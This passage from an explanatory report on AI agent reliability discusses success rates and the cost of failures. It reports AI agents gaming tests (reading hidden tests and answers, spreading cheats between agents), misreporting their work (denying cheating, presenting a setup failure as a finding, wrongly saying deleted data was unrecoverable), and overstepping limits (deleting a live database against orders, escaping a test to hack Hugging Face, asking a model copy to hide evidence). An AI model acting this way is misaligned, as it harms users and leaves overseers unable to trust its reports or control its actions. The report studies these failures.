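| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 124 × V |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 23 × V |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 12 × V |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 4.4 × V |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.96 × V |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.59 × V |

If these rates carried over to a company's own work, cheating alone would use up four-fifths of the failures that a 99% standard allows GPT-6.2 Astra, and it would make the two Claude models miss the standard. The rates may not carry over, because a test of cheating has to offer chances to cheat, and many jobs offer fewer. The test also has only 25 scenarios, so a model could score 4% by always cheating in one scenario and never in the others.

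#### How cheating distorts measured success

In June 2026, METR calculated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways, but could not get a firm figure because the model cheated. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

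| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Counted as success | over 270 h | none given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The first treatment is the right one for unsupervised work, because a customer who wanted a working program didn't get one. But a manager who saw only which runs passed their tests would get a result close to the third, and would think the agent could handle tasks more than 20 times as long.

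Cheating can also inflate success rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs of hacking exercises by 22 models. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but honestly solved the task only 26.1% of the time, so more than a third of the passes were cheats. The models cheated by searching the web for published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system's files. Looking up a known solution would be acceptable in many jobs, though reading the answer from the testing system would not.

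Telling models not to cheat helps, but not enough. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under one of the anti-cheating prompts than with no such prompt. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated isn't reliable either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

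A low measured rate may therefore mean that a model cheats less, or that it hides its cheating better. METR found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, and warned that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. Sol had already given some grounds for that concern, as the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may still be accurate, but it covers only the cheating that Gray Swan could detect.

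#### Cheating that spreads

The 100 failures a day from the earlier example could be much harder to manage if they arrived together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted cheated 94% of the time, and 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

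A company whose agents share a record of past work could therefore see almost no cheating for weeks and then a great deal in one day, and it would not be able to predict the change from its average success rate. Vaid's results suggest keeping rejected cheats out of any record that other agents read. But agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one.

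### Work held to a professional standard

An AI model can meet most of a task's requirements and still produce work that an employer would not accept as submitted. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in October 2026, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch marked the results against the requirements it uses for staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. The newer models in Hong's November test also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

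An agent can score 65% without succeeding at 65% of its tasks. If a task had 20 requirements and the agent met each independently, it would have to meet each one 99.95% of the time to satisfy all 20 in 99% of runs. The test shows that none of the outputs was ready to use without a person's involvement, but it doesn't show that they were worthless, because requirements aren't independent and a reviewer can fix a small omission in a minute.

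One of the October failures would have been hard to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues recognised that the setup was at fault, but a reader with only the finished report might well have believed the finding and acted on it.

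Paid freelance work gives a stricter comparison. In the Remote Labor Index, run by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, people compare an agent's work with a professional's on the same project. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8, and 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Marcus predicted in May that Claude Mythos Preview would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%. Fable 5 is a different model, but its score is consistent with his wider point that long horizons on software tasks are weak evidence of ability at other work.

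Human level on this index is below 100%, however, because if two equally good professionals did the same project, each would presumably do worse some of the time. An agent as good as the typical freelancer might therefore score somewhat above 50%. Fable 5 is far below even that level.

### Failures in deployment

Agents' behavior in real use matters most for estimating L. The largest public collection of incidents is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, which gathers 3,607 that users described on GitHub and internet forums. A language model sorted the incidents, and nobody verified them. The model rated 79% as negligible or minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. About one in six involved a destructive action, such as deleting files.

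These shares can't be turned into failure rates, because nobody knows how many runs went well and users are more likely to write about a dramatic failure than a dull one. They do suggest why typical cases are a poor guide to L. If a severe incident cost $10,000 and any other cost $100, to use invented figures, the severe ones would make up about 78% of the total loss. With real costs too, a company that based L on the incidents it usually sees would underestimate it.

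Sometimes the loss falls on someone other than the developer. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A developer that counted only its own losses would set L too low for this kind of failure and therefore accept too low a success rate.

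A well-known case from 2025 combined a destructive action with a false report. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding company. He said the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, but he would have lost it permanently if he had believed the agent.

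Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use during development from the live ones. This greatly reduced the damage a failure could do, though it didn't make the agent more reliable. In the first table, cutting L from $10,000 to $100 lowers the break-even rate from 99.1% to 52.5%, a rate that current agents can reach on tasks that take a person many hours.
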